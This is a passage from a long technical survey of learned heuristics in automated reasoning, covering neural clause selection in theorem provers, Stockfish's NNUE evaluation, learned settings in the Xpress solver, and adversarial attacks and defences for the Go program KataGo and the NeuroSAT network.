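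The default strategy solved two problems of this rating in five shuffled runs. That comparison somewhat favours the network, because 30 cycles with 30 versions of the network give each problem many more chances than five runs do. The lack of a separate test set matters less here because the default strategy had solved none of the 130 problems in the runs that started the training, so the network had no proofs of them to copy.

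### Problems from proof assistants

Chvalovský and colleagues repeated the training on four collections. Besides TPTP, they used theorems from the Mizar library, from the proof assistant Isabelle, and from Coq by way of a translation tool called CoqHammer. They trained a separate network for each collection:

| Collection | Test problems | Default strategy | With network | Gain on test problems | Gain on training problems |
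|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar40 | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% | 113.4% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| CoqHammer | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% | 248.3% |
| TPTP | none | – | – | – | 27.6% |

These differences are far too large to be luck, since random shuffling changed the default strategy's total on TPTP by less than 1%, from 8,574 to 8,511.

The Mizar and Isabelle test problems are random samples, so a test theorem may have a closely related training theorem in the same library. The CoqHammer test problems came from separate packages whose lemmas and symbols never occur in training, which may be why so much more of the training gain disappeared there. The 93.5% gain is better evidence of how much the network would help someone working on a new theory, though the baseline prover solved only 8% of the problems.

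### Guidance outside the training collection

These gains usually do not carry over to other collections. Chvalovský and colleagues found that, as training continued, each network improved on its own collection but got worse on the others, eventually performing below the default strategy there.

The only exception was the network trained on TPTP, which beat the default strategy on Mizar problems. But TPTP contains 1,840 problems from Mizar. When the researchers retrained the network without them, it soon did worse than the default on Mizar as well.

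A single network, trained for 17 days on all four collections together, nearly matched the specialists. It reached 100.0% of the specialist's performance on TPTP, 99.4% on Mizar, 101.4% on Isabelle and 95.3% on CoqHammer. So network size does not explain why the specialists did not do well on the other collections. The researchers suggest that the graph network identifies the kind of problem and that the scoring then varies by kind.

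They also guess that much of a network's benefit comes from keeping the details of how a problem encodes types from getting in the way of the search, and little of it from general knowledge of how to prove theorems. First-order logic in its basic form has no types, so a translator must find another way to express that a variable stands for, say, a number. The Mizar problems use guards, which are additional conditions such as "if x is a number". The Isabelle problems use tags, which are functions wrapped around terms to mark their type. The two methods can turn similar mathematics into very different graphs.

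An earlier result fits this guess. In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) trained a version of ENIGMA on an old release of the Mizar library and tested it on 13,370 theorems from articles added later. These articles contained many new terms and lemmas, though they still came from Mizar. ENIGMA's advantage over plain E was 58.2% on the new theorems and 56.1% on the old release. Like Suda's system, ENIGMA works with anonymous symbols, so new terminology may not affect it. But it also kept E's ordinary queues, which would have limited the damage from bad guidance.

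Settings that a person can read also fail to transfer. Chvalovský and colleagues used a search program to tune Vampire's ordinary options, without any network, separately for each collection. The settings tuned for Isabelle and for CoqHammer did worse than the default on TPTP and Mizar, and the reverse was mostly true. A reader can at least see some of what changed. Vampire selects 16 clauses by age for every one by weight under the Isabelle settings, and four under the CoqHammer settings, so the search tends to be much broader than under the default.

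### Comparing the scores of individual clauses

To find out why the networks transfer so badly, Chvalovský and colleagues looked at single searches. While one network guided the prover, a second scored the same clauses without influencing the search. Raw scores from two networks aren't comparable, so they compared where each network would place a clause in the queue.

In one TPTP problem, the network trained on TPTP led Vampire to a proof in about 160 selections, and no clause of the proof was ever further back than about 50th in the queue. When the researchers ranked the same waiting clauses by the CoqHammer network's scores, several clauses of the proof were very far back. The last one, which the TPTP network had put at the front, would have entered the queue at about position 8,000. A failing network more often gave poor scores to many crucial clauses, though it could in principle misjudge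 just one or two.

A network that ranks a clause from one proof badly may still succeed by leading the prover to a different proof. On one problem derived from Mizar, the prover found a proof in 389 selections with the TPTP network and a different one in 338 with the Mizar network. Each proof included a different 51-symbol clause. The Mizar network gave a very poor score to the clause from the TPTP network's proof and a much better score to the one from its own. A checker could accept either proof, but a mathematician would see different arguments in them.

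The Mizar network failed on a harder version of the same theorem, which came with many facts the proof did not need. The researchers suggest this may be because each theorem in its training problems came only with the facts used in the human author's proof, so the network had no practice in ignoring irrelevant ones.

They describe this work as painstaking, and it produced no single dominant explanation. The guess about encodings is plausible, but no experiment has tested it directly, for example by translating the same theorems both ways and comparing the results. Their case studies show that someone with access to the networks can identify the clauses on which two of them disagree, though finding out why they disagree is much harder.

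### Guiding a weaker set of rules

Modern provers also limit which inferences are allowed. They fix an ordering of terms and generally use an equation only to replace a larger term with a smaller one. The ordering also restricts which parts of a clause can be used in an inference. Without these limits, a prover generates many more clauses and often runs out of time or memory before it finds a proof.

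Chvalovský and colleagues removed the ordering from Vampire and trained a network to guide what remained. The results on TPTP were:

| Rules | Without network | With network |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ordering | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Default | 55.3% | 70.3% |

With the network, the weakened prover solved more problems than the unguided default. Good selection can therefore make up for the loss of inference rules that took decades to refine, at least within this budget. But the rules still helped. When the network guided both provers, the one with the ordering solved nine percentage points more of the problems.

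In *Make E Smart Again*, Goertzel (2020) stripped the prover E of its ordering and its more advanced heuristics. With five seconds per problem, the stripped prover solved 3,872 of 57,880 Mizar problems, compared with 14,526 for a strong ordinary strategy. Many rounds of training with ENIGMA raised the stripped prover's total to 15,990, but the training examples came partly from searches by stronger strategies. Training only on the stripped prover's own searches slightly more than doubled the number of problems it solved, leaving it well behind the ordinary strategy. An earlier model combined with the ordinary strategy had solved more than 25,000.

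Looser rules have a theoretical advantage because an ordering can rule out a formula's short proofs and leave only long ones. Chvalovský and colleagues found several hard set-theory problems that for a long time only the guided, unordered prover could solve. A strategy with the standard ordering eventually solved them too, so the researchers could not confirm that this advantage matters in practice.

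### Many strategies instead of one

All of these gains were measured by comparing one strategy with and without a network. In practice, people run provers with a schedule of many strategies, one after another or in parallel, because a problem that defeats one strategy may be easy for another. Other strategies in the schedule would have solved some of the problems that a network adds to one strategy.

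Chvalovský and colleagues measured this on TPTP. They first built five strategies that complement one another and trained a network for each. They then let a program look for new strategies for 20 days, once without networks and once with them. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 15,500:

| Strategies | Without networks | With networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of the five | 9,265 | 11,264 | 21.6% |
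| All five | 10,719 | 12,207 | 13.9% |
| Everything found in 20 days | 12,720 | 13,247 | 4.1% |

The last row compares 569 plain strategies with a pool that also includes 244 guided ones. The guided strategies alone solved 13,195 problems, so the plain ones added only 52. Guided strategies solved 527 problems that no plain strategy did. By this measure, the networks made nearly all the plain strategies unnecessary but only slightly extended what Vampire can prove.

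Part of the reason is that strategies become more alike when a network guides them. Several of the five differ in their settings for the age and weight queues, which a guided prover does not use. Adding the other four strategies therefore improved on the best guided strategy by only 8.4%, compared with 15.7% for the best plain one. A single network trained on all five strategies did almost as well as five separate ones, solving 12,195 problems instead of 12,207.

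The result changes when time is short. A complete run through the combined schedule takes about half an hour on one processor core, but the usual limit for the whole schedule is about 12 seconds. Within that limit, the plain schedule solved 67.8% of the problems and the combined one solved 76.1%, or 12.2% more. The default strategy with its own network solved about 70% in the same time, slightly more than the best mixture of plain strategies.

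These percentages are probably somewhat too high for new problems, because the researchers built the schedules, trained the networks and counted the solutions on the same library. Jakubův and colleagues report that an earlier schedule of 14 strategies for Mizar solved 44.1% of the problems its developers had used to build it, but 40.6% of the whole library. An error of that size would affect both schedules, and it could be larger for the guided one, since its networks also learned from these problems.

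Which of the two gains matters more depends on how long the user will wait. A mathematician who runs a prover overnight on one hard lemma would see a gain closer to the 4.1%. Someone who calls the prover from a proof assistant usually waits only a few seconds, and the network makes an answer in that time noticeably more likely.

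## The record of deployed chess engines and commercial solvers

Researchers ran most of the swap experiments above on programs they had modified for the purpose. Stockfish, a free chess engine that many players use to analyse their games, has had a learned heuristic switched on in every release since September 2020. Volunteers lend their computers to test proposed changes, often over tens of thousands of games, so the heuristic's effect on playing strength is unusually well measured.

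Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. Until 2020 its evaluation function was a formula that experts had written by hand and tuned in test games. The replacement was NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a kind of network that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, or Japanese chess.

### How the network updates its score

Stockfish scores millions of positions per second, and most differ from the previous one by a single move. Its neural network, NNUE, therefore reuses most of its last calculation and updates only what the move affects. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains how the first version of the network worked.

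The input is a long list of yes-or-no statements such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". Each of the 64 king squares is paired with 640 combinations of another piece and its square. One unused entry for each king square brings the list to 41,024 entries. The program keeps one list from White's point of view and one from Black's. At most 30 statements in each list are true at once, because each piece other than the kings makes one statement true.

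Every statement has 256 learned weights. The network's first layer adds up the weights of the true statements, which gives 256 totals for each side. Suppose White's king is on g1 and a white knight moves from f3 to e5:

1. The program subtracts the 256 weights for "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3" from White's totals.
2. It adds the 256 weights for the same statement with the knight on e5.
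3. If the knight captured a pawn, the program also subtracts the weights for that pawn.
4. It makes the matching changes to Black's totals.
5. It joins the two sets of totals, limits each number to between 0 and 127, and passes all 512 through two small layers of 32 numbers each. These produce the score.

When the search takes the move back, the program reverses the additions and subtractions. If a king moves, every statement in that side's list changes, so the program adds up that side's totals from scratch. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the updated totals exactly match those from a fresh calculation.

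An ordinary move takes two or three additions or subtractions of weight lists per side. Recalculating the first layer in full would take up to 30, and multiplying out the whole table would take 41,024. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights and the later layers only 17,505, so nearly all the weights are in the part that the program rarely has to recalculate in full.

The first networks learned from positions that the old version of Stockfish had scored by searching several moves ahead with its handwritten evaluation function. They learned to estimate the result of that search without searching.

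### From the first test to the removal of the old function

Stockfish's developers added the network to the program on 6 August 2020. The network version played 60,000 games against the handwritten version, with ten seconds per player and a tenth of a second extra per move. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63% with a draw counted as half a point.

Chess players express such results as differences in Elo rating. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score is

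1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and the network's 63% corresponds to a lead of 93 points. In a second match of 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. The network had these leads even though it cut the search speed from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million, according to cp4space.

At first the network was optional and off by default. Later the same day, the developers accepted a change that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and otherwise kept the handwritten function, which was faster. In a short test reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), the mixed version won 560 games, lost 400 and drew 2,208. That is a lead of about 18 Elo points, though such tests stop as soon as the result is convincing, which tends to exaggerate the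 gain.

Stockfish 12, released the next month, was the first version to use the network by default. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported that it was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. The developers attributed the improvement to the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole".

The handwritten function then stayed in the program, unchanged, for five releases. By 2023 Stockfish used it only in positions where a large difference in material had nearly decided the game. The developers removed it in August of that year, and Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* records that the function made up about a quarter of the code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine was about two Elo points weaker without it. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first release without the old function. It also had a second, smaller network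 for easily decided positions.

The two-point loss measures only what the handwritten function still added once the network was doing nearly all the scoring. The difference is far larger when one function replaces the other everywhere. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, puts the handwritten function about 250 points behind, which gives the network version an expected score of 0.81 against the handwritten version.

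### Separating the evaluation from the search

Because the first network halved the search speed, the 93-point gain understates how much better it judged positions. Tests of extra thinking time allow a rough correction for the lost speed. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, eight threads beat one by 327 points in ten-second games, and one thread given eight times as long beat the eight threads by another 66. Eight times as much time therefore added about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. In one-minute games, it added 218 points, or about 73 per doubling.

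If the network was 93 Elo points ahead in ten-second games at half the speed, its lead would have been roughly 220 points with both versions searching the same number of positions. This is an estimate, because the tests used different versions and openings, and Elo differences from separate matches do not add up exactly. A match with equal numbers of positions would measure the difference directly.

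In 2023 the developers ran another test, which isolated the effect of speed. They switched off the incremental update, so the program computed the first layer from scratch for every position. It gave positions the same scores as before but examined 46% fewer of them per second, and it lost about 68 points. The slower calculation alone therefore lost more than half as many points as the program had gained when the network was introduced.

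Other evidence suggests that the network's weights affected playing strength. In July and August 2020, before Stockfish officially adopted NNUE, rebel13.nl's *stockfish nnue* listed results for a series of networks against Stockfish 11. Training increased the lead from 33 points with the network of 16 July to 99 points with that of 2 August.

In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) similarly changed a Chinese chess engine. They replaced a simple table, which gave each piece a value for each square, with a network of about 208,000 weights (0.6 megabytes). The new version won 65% of its games against the old one, a gain of about 100 rating points. They had trained the network on scores derived from the same table, using only quiet positions, where no capture or threat was about to change the balance. Such a table is easier to beat than Stockfish's handwritten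 function, so the gain is not directly comparable with Stockfish's.

Stockfish prunes more than the lines that alpha-beta search can safely ignore. It also skips lines that merely look unpromising, or searches them less deeply. Its documentation estimates that the program discards more than 90% of moves. In a search to depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per position on average. Because of this pruning, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a complete search to a lower depth would find.

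Several of these pruning rules compare the evaluation with a threshold. Replacing the evaluation function therefore changes which lines the program examines, not just how it scores them, and thresholds tuned for one function may suit another badly. In August 2020 the search was still tuned for the handwritten function, which probably held the network back. By 2023 the developers had spent three years tuning the search for networks, while the handwritten function had not changed. The 250-point gap therefore includes the effects of better networks and a search tuned for them, and nobody knows how well a handwritten function would have done with the same three years of work.

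The search itself changed greatly in that time. In a single test from the starting position, the last handwritten version examined 23.5 billion positions to reach depth 49, Stockfish 12 examined 21.1 billion, and Stockfish 17 examined 357 million. These counts suggest that the network hardly changed the size of the search at first and that most of the reduction came later. They do not measure strength, because each version prunes differently and depth therefore means something different in each.

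Comparisons between releases measure all of these changes together. Stockfish 14 and 17 both use networks, but Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The measured gain also depends on the openings. In a tournament between nine releases, Stockfish 12 gained 174 points over Stockfish 11 with two sets of starting positions and 217 with the third.

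Stockfish can consult endgame tables that give the correct result for every position with up to six pieces. The tables added about 16 points to Stockfish 11, about 7 to Stockfish 12, and less than 3 to Stockfish 15. The drop at Stockfish 12 suggests that the network already judged many endings well, although stronger play before the ending may also have made the tables less useful.

Nearly all of these tests match Stockfish against other versions of Stockfish. If two versions misjudge the same kind of position, neither is likely to exploit the mistake, so it has little effect on the rating. In Go, researchers found a serious weakness of this kind in the program KataGo only by training an opponent to look for one.

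### The networks in 2026

The first layer of the original network produced 256 totals for each side. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (2023) records an increase in this number from 1,024 to 1,536 in May 2023. A later version had 3,072.

In November 2025 the developers added inputs that encode which piece attacks which other piece. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes this change as the result of more than half a year of work by many contributors. Previously, the inputs encoded only where each piece stands, and the network's later layers had to work out the attacks from those positions. Because a single move can start or end several attacks, each update now takes more computation.

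The first layer became narrower again to make up for this. In a forum discussion, *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), the developer who submitted the change put the new network at about 100 megabytes, with a first layer of probably 1,024 totals, and estimated that a network three times as large would be about 100 points weaker. The original network's weights took up about 21 megabytes.

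In February 2026 Stockfish's developers dropped the statements about attacks on kings, since a player can never leave the king under attack. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) reports that this saved 13 megabytes without a measurable loss of strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to 5 September 2026. That release removed more of the attack statements, added statements about pairs of pawns, and gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18. It also dropped the second network, which had done poorly in some positions.

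The networks also no longer learn from the handwritten function. The developers trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine with much larger networks. Any systematic error in Leela's scores could pass into Stockfish's network, although the search might correct it during play.

### What a reader of the engine lost

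The handwritten score was a sum of named terms, such as material, pawn structure, piece mobility and king safety, and a user could display a table showing how much each contributed. If the program scored White half a pawn ahead, the table might show that most of that advantage came from White's safer king. A player could then examine the board and disagree with that assessment.

The network's first layer also adds up one contribution from each true statement, but each contribution is a list of hundreds of unlabeled numbers. Later layers combine these numbers in ways that depend on everything else on the board. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *PAWN* that the evaluations of modern engines "remain opaque".

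Recent versions of Stockfish offer a limited breakdown. A command removes each piece in turn, scores the position again and prints the difference. It also splits the network's output into a part labelled material and a part labelled positional. Tang and colleagues use the same idea of removal to define the value of a piece x in position P:

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is the engine's evaluation. They used scores from Stockfish 17, after a search to depth 20, to train a separate network that predicts these values. For a black bishop blocked by White's pawns, it predicted a value of 4.5 pawns. For an active bishop on the same square in another game, it predicted 9.5.

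These values show which pieces matter to the score, but they do not add up to it. Suppose two white pieces each guard against the same checkmate. Removing either one hardly changes the score, so both seem almost worthless, yet removing both loses the game. The method also cannot value a king, because a position without one is illegal. And it does not reveal whether a bishop is valuable because it attacks the enemy king or because it protects a pawn, which the old table at least partly did.

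The meaning of the displayed score has also changed. A score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth about one pawn, but since Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, it has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A score of 0 means both sides are equally likely to win, though at Stockfish's level the game will almost certainly be a draw. The developers fitted the scale to games Stockfish played against itself, at one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, so the probabilities do not apply to two club players. The score is now a clearer forecast, but players can no longer relate it to the pieces on the board.

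The displayed score comes from the whole search, and the network's output is only one part of that. Stockfish 18 also adjusts the network's scores during a search, based on patterns it has found so far. The same position can therefore receive different adjusted scores at different points in a search, even though the network's output for that position stays the same.

An outsider can still compare Stockfish with and without its neural network by using an old version. Stockfish 16.1 removed the setting that turned the network off, but SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, part of a standard set of computer speed tests, includes a version that can evaluate positions either way. Stockfish also has a documented setting for loading a different network file, so an outsider can compare two compatible networks in the same program.

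### Learned settings in a commercial solver

Integer-programming solvers have not gone through a comparable replacement. FICO, which makes the commercial solver Xpress, has described two learned components, and both choose a setting for a whole problem rather than the variable to branch on.

One of them chooses how to scale the problem. Before it starts, a solver multiplies the constraints and variables by constants to avoid having very large and very small coefficients side by side. This leaves the problem mathematically the same but changes how rounding errors build up. Xpress can use its standard method or Curtis–Reid scaling, which picks the constants by a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the coefficients. Curtis–Reid scaling often makes the calculation more stable, but it can make the solver slower.

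Berthold and Hendel (2021), in *Learning to Scale Mixed-Integer Programs*, fitted regression models that predict which scaling method will be more stable on a given problem. They trained the models to predict the attention level rather than solving time. The attention level runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the relaxations are sensitive to small numerical errors. Xpress has used the learned choice by default since version 8.9.

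This model only chooses between two valid ways of writing the same problem, but its choice can affect whether the answer is right. The guarantee that branch and bound never loses the optimum depends on exact arithmetic. Commercial solvers round their numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, often up to about one part in a million. On a badly scaled problem, rounding errors can make a solver discard the part of the search space that contains the best solution, or accept a solution that breaks a constraint once the scaling is undone.

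The other component decides whether to use local cuts. A cut is a constraint that removes fractional solutions of the relaxation without removing any whole-number solution. Solvers usually add cuts at the top of the search tree, where they apply to the whole problem. They can also add local cuts further down, which apply only to that part of the tree. Local cuts tighten the bounds but make each relaxation slower to solve.

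In *Learning to Use Local Cuts*, Berthold, Francobaldi and Hendel (2022) trained a regression forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much local cuts would speed up or slow down the Xpress solver. They report that using these predictions improved Xpress's performance on a public collection of varied problems. Valid cuts do not remove any whole-number solutions, so apart from rounding errors, a wrong prediction can only slow the solver down.

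Each component chooses once between two options the solver already had, so on any problem a bad prediction can do no more harm than setting the worse option by hand. A learned branching rule has no such limit, because it makes a new choice at every node.

### Competition results

Stockfish has dominated engine tournaments since it adopted the network. By the release of Stockfish 17, it had won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship nine times in a row. These wins are weak evidence of how much the network contributes, because nearly all the leading engines now use networks of the same type, as Tan and Watkinson Medina note. The engines also differ in their training data, search and amount of testing.

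In 2013 a learning system called MaLARea won the division for problems with very large sets of axioms at CASC, the annual competition for theorem provers. Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil (2014) describe the margin as large in *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5*. MaLARea learns from earlier proofs which available facts are likely to help with a new theorem, and passes only those to an ordinary prover.

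Unlike clause selection, MaLARea's selection of facts leaves some out entirely, so the prover cannot use them in that attempt. MaLARea compensates by trying many different selections and learning from each success. The competition ranked the complete system, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from learning and how much from repeated attempts.

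## Tests by an adversary

Stockfish's rating comes from games against opponents that were not looking for its particular mistakes. A rating, like a count of solved problems, weights each error by how often it comes up. Suppose a program loses every game in which a certain shape appears on the board, and the shape appears in one game in a thousand. The program would otherwise have won about half of those games against an equal opponent, so the error lowers its average score from 50% to 49.95%, or about a third of an Elo point. An ordinary match would never detect such a small difference, but an opponent who can produce the shape at will wins every game.

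Swap experiments also miss a heuristic's worst errors, because they average over problems that nobody chose to reveal those errors. An adversary looks for positions that make one particular heuristic fail, and so measures how much damage its worst errors can do. The best-documented case is the Go program KataGo.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network. The attackers could run this network on any position but could not read its weights. During a game, their program could only place stones or pass.

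The adversary learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weaker versions, moved on to stronger ones as it began to win, and finally faced the strongest version, which searched more and more as training continued.

A game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 of these games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. The team then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result can still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

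Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the defended version, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring, but its network treats the ring as safe. The network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

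The usual measure of search is the number of visits, each of which is one path down the search tree. The adversary's results against the two versions of KataGo were:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
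| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. With only fifty games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% may be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

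The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, so its wins come from a specific error in KataGo rather than better play. An expert player on the team studied its games and then used the same plan without a computer's help, winning 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. The player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

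A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, objected that finding this one weakness had taken the attackers a significant fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. That is a fair measure of how hard the weakness was to find, but it matters less for how serious the weakness is, since people can now learn the method from published games.

Although nobody knows the right move in most Go positions, the expert could usually identify the last move in these games at which KataGo could still have won. The network's error therefore affected the correctness of KataGo's play, even though every move was legal and the search worked as designed.

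### Why more search helped only in part

KataGo's network decides which moves the search explores and scores the positions where it stops. If the network treats the ring as safe, it rates moves that attack the ring as wasted, so the search seldom follows them as far as the capture. Most of the positions scored on the way contain the same ring and get the same wrong score, so averaging them does not remove the error. Unlimited search would never misjudge a position, because it would follow every continuation to the end of the game.

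A short calculation shows how slowly extra search overcomes this. In the basic form of Monte Carlo tree search with a network, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. If a move's average result is worse than the best move's by Δ, the program keeps returning to it only while the second term is larger than about Δ. The move therefore gets roughly c·P·√N/Δ visits. With c = 1, P = 1% and Δ = 0.1, that is about ten of the first 10,000 visits and about 100 of the first million.

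With a hundred times as much search, KataGo thus examines the underrated move only ten times as often. If the attack then needs a second underrated move, KataGo examines that one only about three times as often. KataGo uses a refined version of this formula, and its estimates change once the search finds the capture, but a trap many moves long can stay hidden for a very long time.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. It preferred a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The adversary in those games was an early version that had trained only against KataGo at low visit counts. When the fully trained version beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came later, on average 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 for the early version. The team also gave KataGo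 a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The table of win rates may overstate how much search helped KataGo. To save computation, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. In one test, the early adversary instead simulated KataGo's search exactly and won every game. This simulation takes too much computation to try when KataGo searches deeply.

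### Attempts at defence

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. Such a network could count the empty points around a group by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding the empty points next to each one. This works for a chain with loose ends, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same points again, which makes the ring look safer than it is. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the other important features.

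Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had very few examples to learn a better method from. If the explanation is right, adding examples of rings to the training or using a different kind of network might help.

KataGo's developers first tried adding examples to its training, and from December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from positions with a ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games when the network used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

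Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
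| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

By the end of 2023, KataGo's training included many more ring positions. The adversary that beat this version at 512 visits had trained with 6% as much computation and did not use a ring. KataGo gave it two stones for no reason, then could not make the recapture it needed because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu explains that this blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the one involving the ring. He found that the network's predictions for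 these positions were the same under every version of the repetition rule. The rule almost never affects who wins, so the network had apparently not learned to account for it. KataGo's developers added examples of the new attacks in February 2024, but another adversary still won most of its games against the network of May 2024.

**Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training a KataGo network to resist it, for nine rounds. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary, trained with 26% of that network's computation, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had not played the intermediate networks, needed less than 5% of the computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore increased the computation needed for an attack,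 at least for an adversary that had not trained against the intermediate networks.

A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, without passing information from neighbour to neighbour, so it should not have the weakness if convolution is the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch and estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at twice that many visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. These results count against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution, but the shortage of examples remains a plausible cause.

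Each defence worked well against the attacks the network had trained on. Wu notes that ring positions differ in many ways, such as ring size, the space inside the ring and the stones around it, and that each adversary probably learns only the first one or two variants that work. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but what the networks learned from one variant did not transfer to the next. Training against more variants might eventually fix this, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

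KataGo has changed since those tests. Its training page lists a very strong new network from April 2026, and in the summer the developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these play better and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some. The new networks may also be harder to attack, but their playing strength is not evidence of this, since the ring attack beat KataGo even when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human.

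Large rings are so rare that the weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but it does matter when an opponent chooses the positions.

### Changing the problem instead

A SAT or integer-programming solver has no opponent, but an adversary could choose the problems it is given. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes the closest equivalent in Go, an automatic search that found slightly altered positions where strong programs made trivial mistakes, even with tree search. Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic, because an opponent who could add stones to the board would have easier ways to win. The objection doesn't apply to solvers, since whoever writes a problem can include any constraint.

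Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, altered formulas to fool NeuroSAT, a network that receives a logical formula and predicts whether it has a solution. To show that a prediction is wrong, the attacker has to know the right answer for the altered formula. Solving each one would take too long, so the team used only changes that provably preserve the answer:

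- If the formula has a known solution, the attacker may add or remove alternatives within its clauses, as long as every clause keeps at least one alternative that the solution makes true.
- If the formula has no solution, the attacker may remove alternatives, as long as no clause becomes empty. A clause with fewer alternatives is only harder to satisfy.
- If the formula has no solution, the attacker may also add, remove or change clauses, as long as some set of clauses that contradict one another remains.

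This leaves an attacker a lot of freedom. In the 22-variable example, the formula has no solution as long as it contains the four contradictory clauses about *a* and *b*, so the attacker can add thousands of other clauses without making it solvable.

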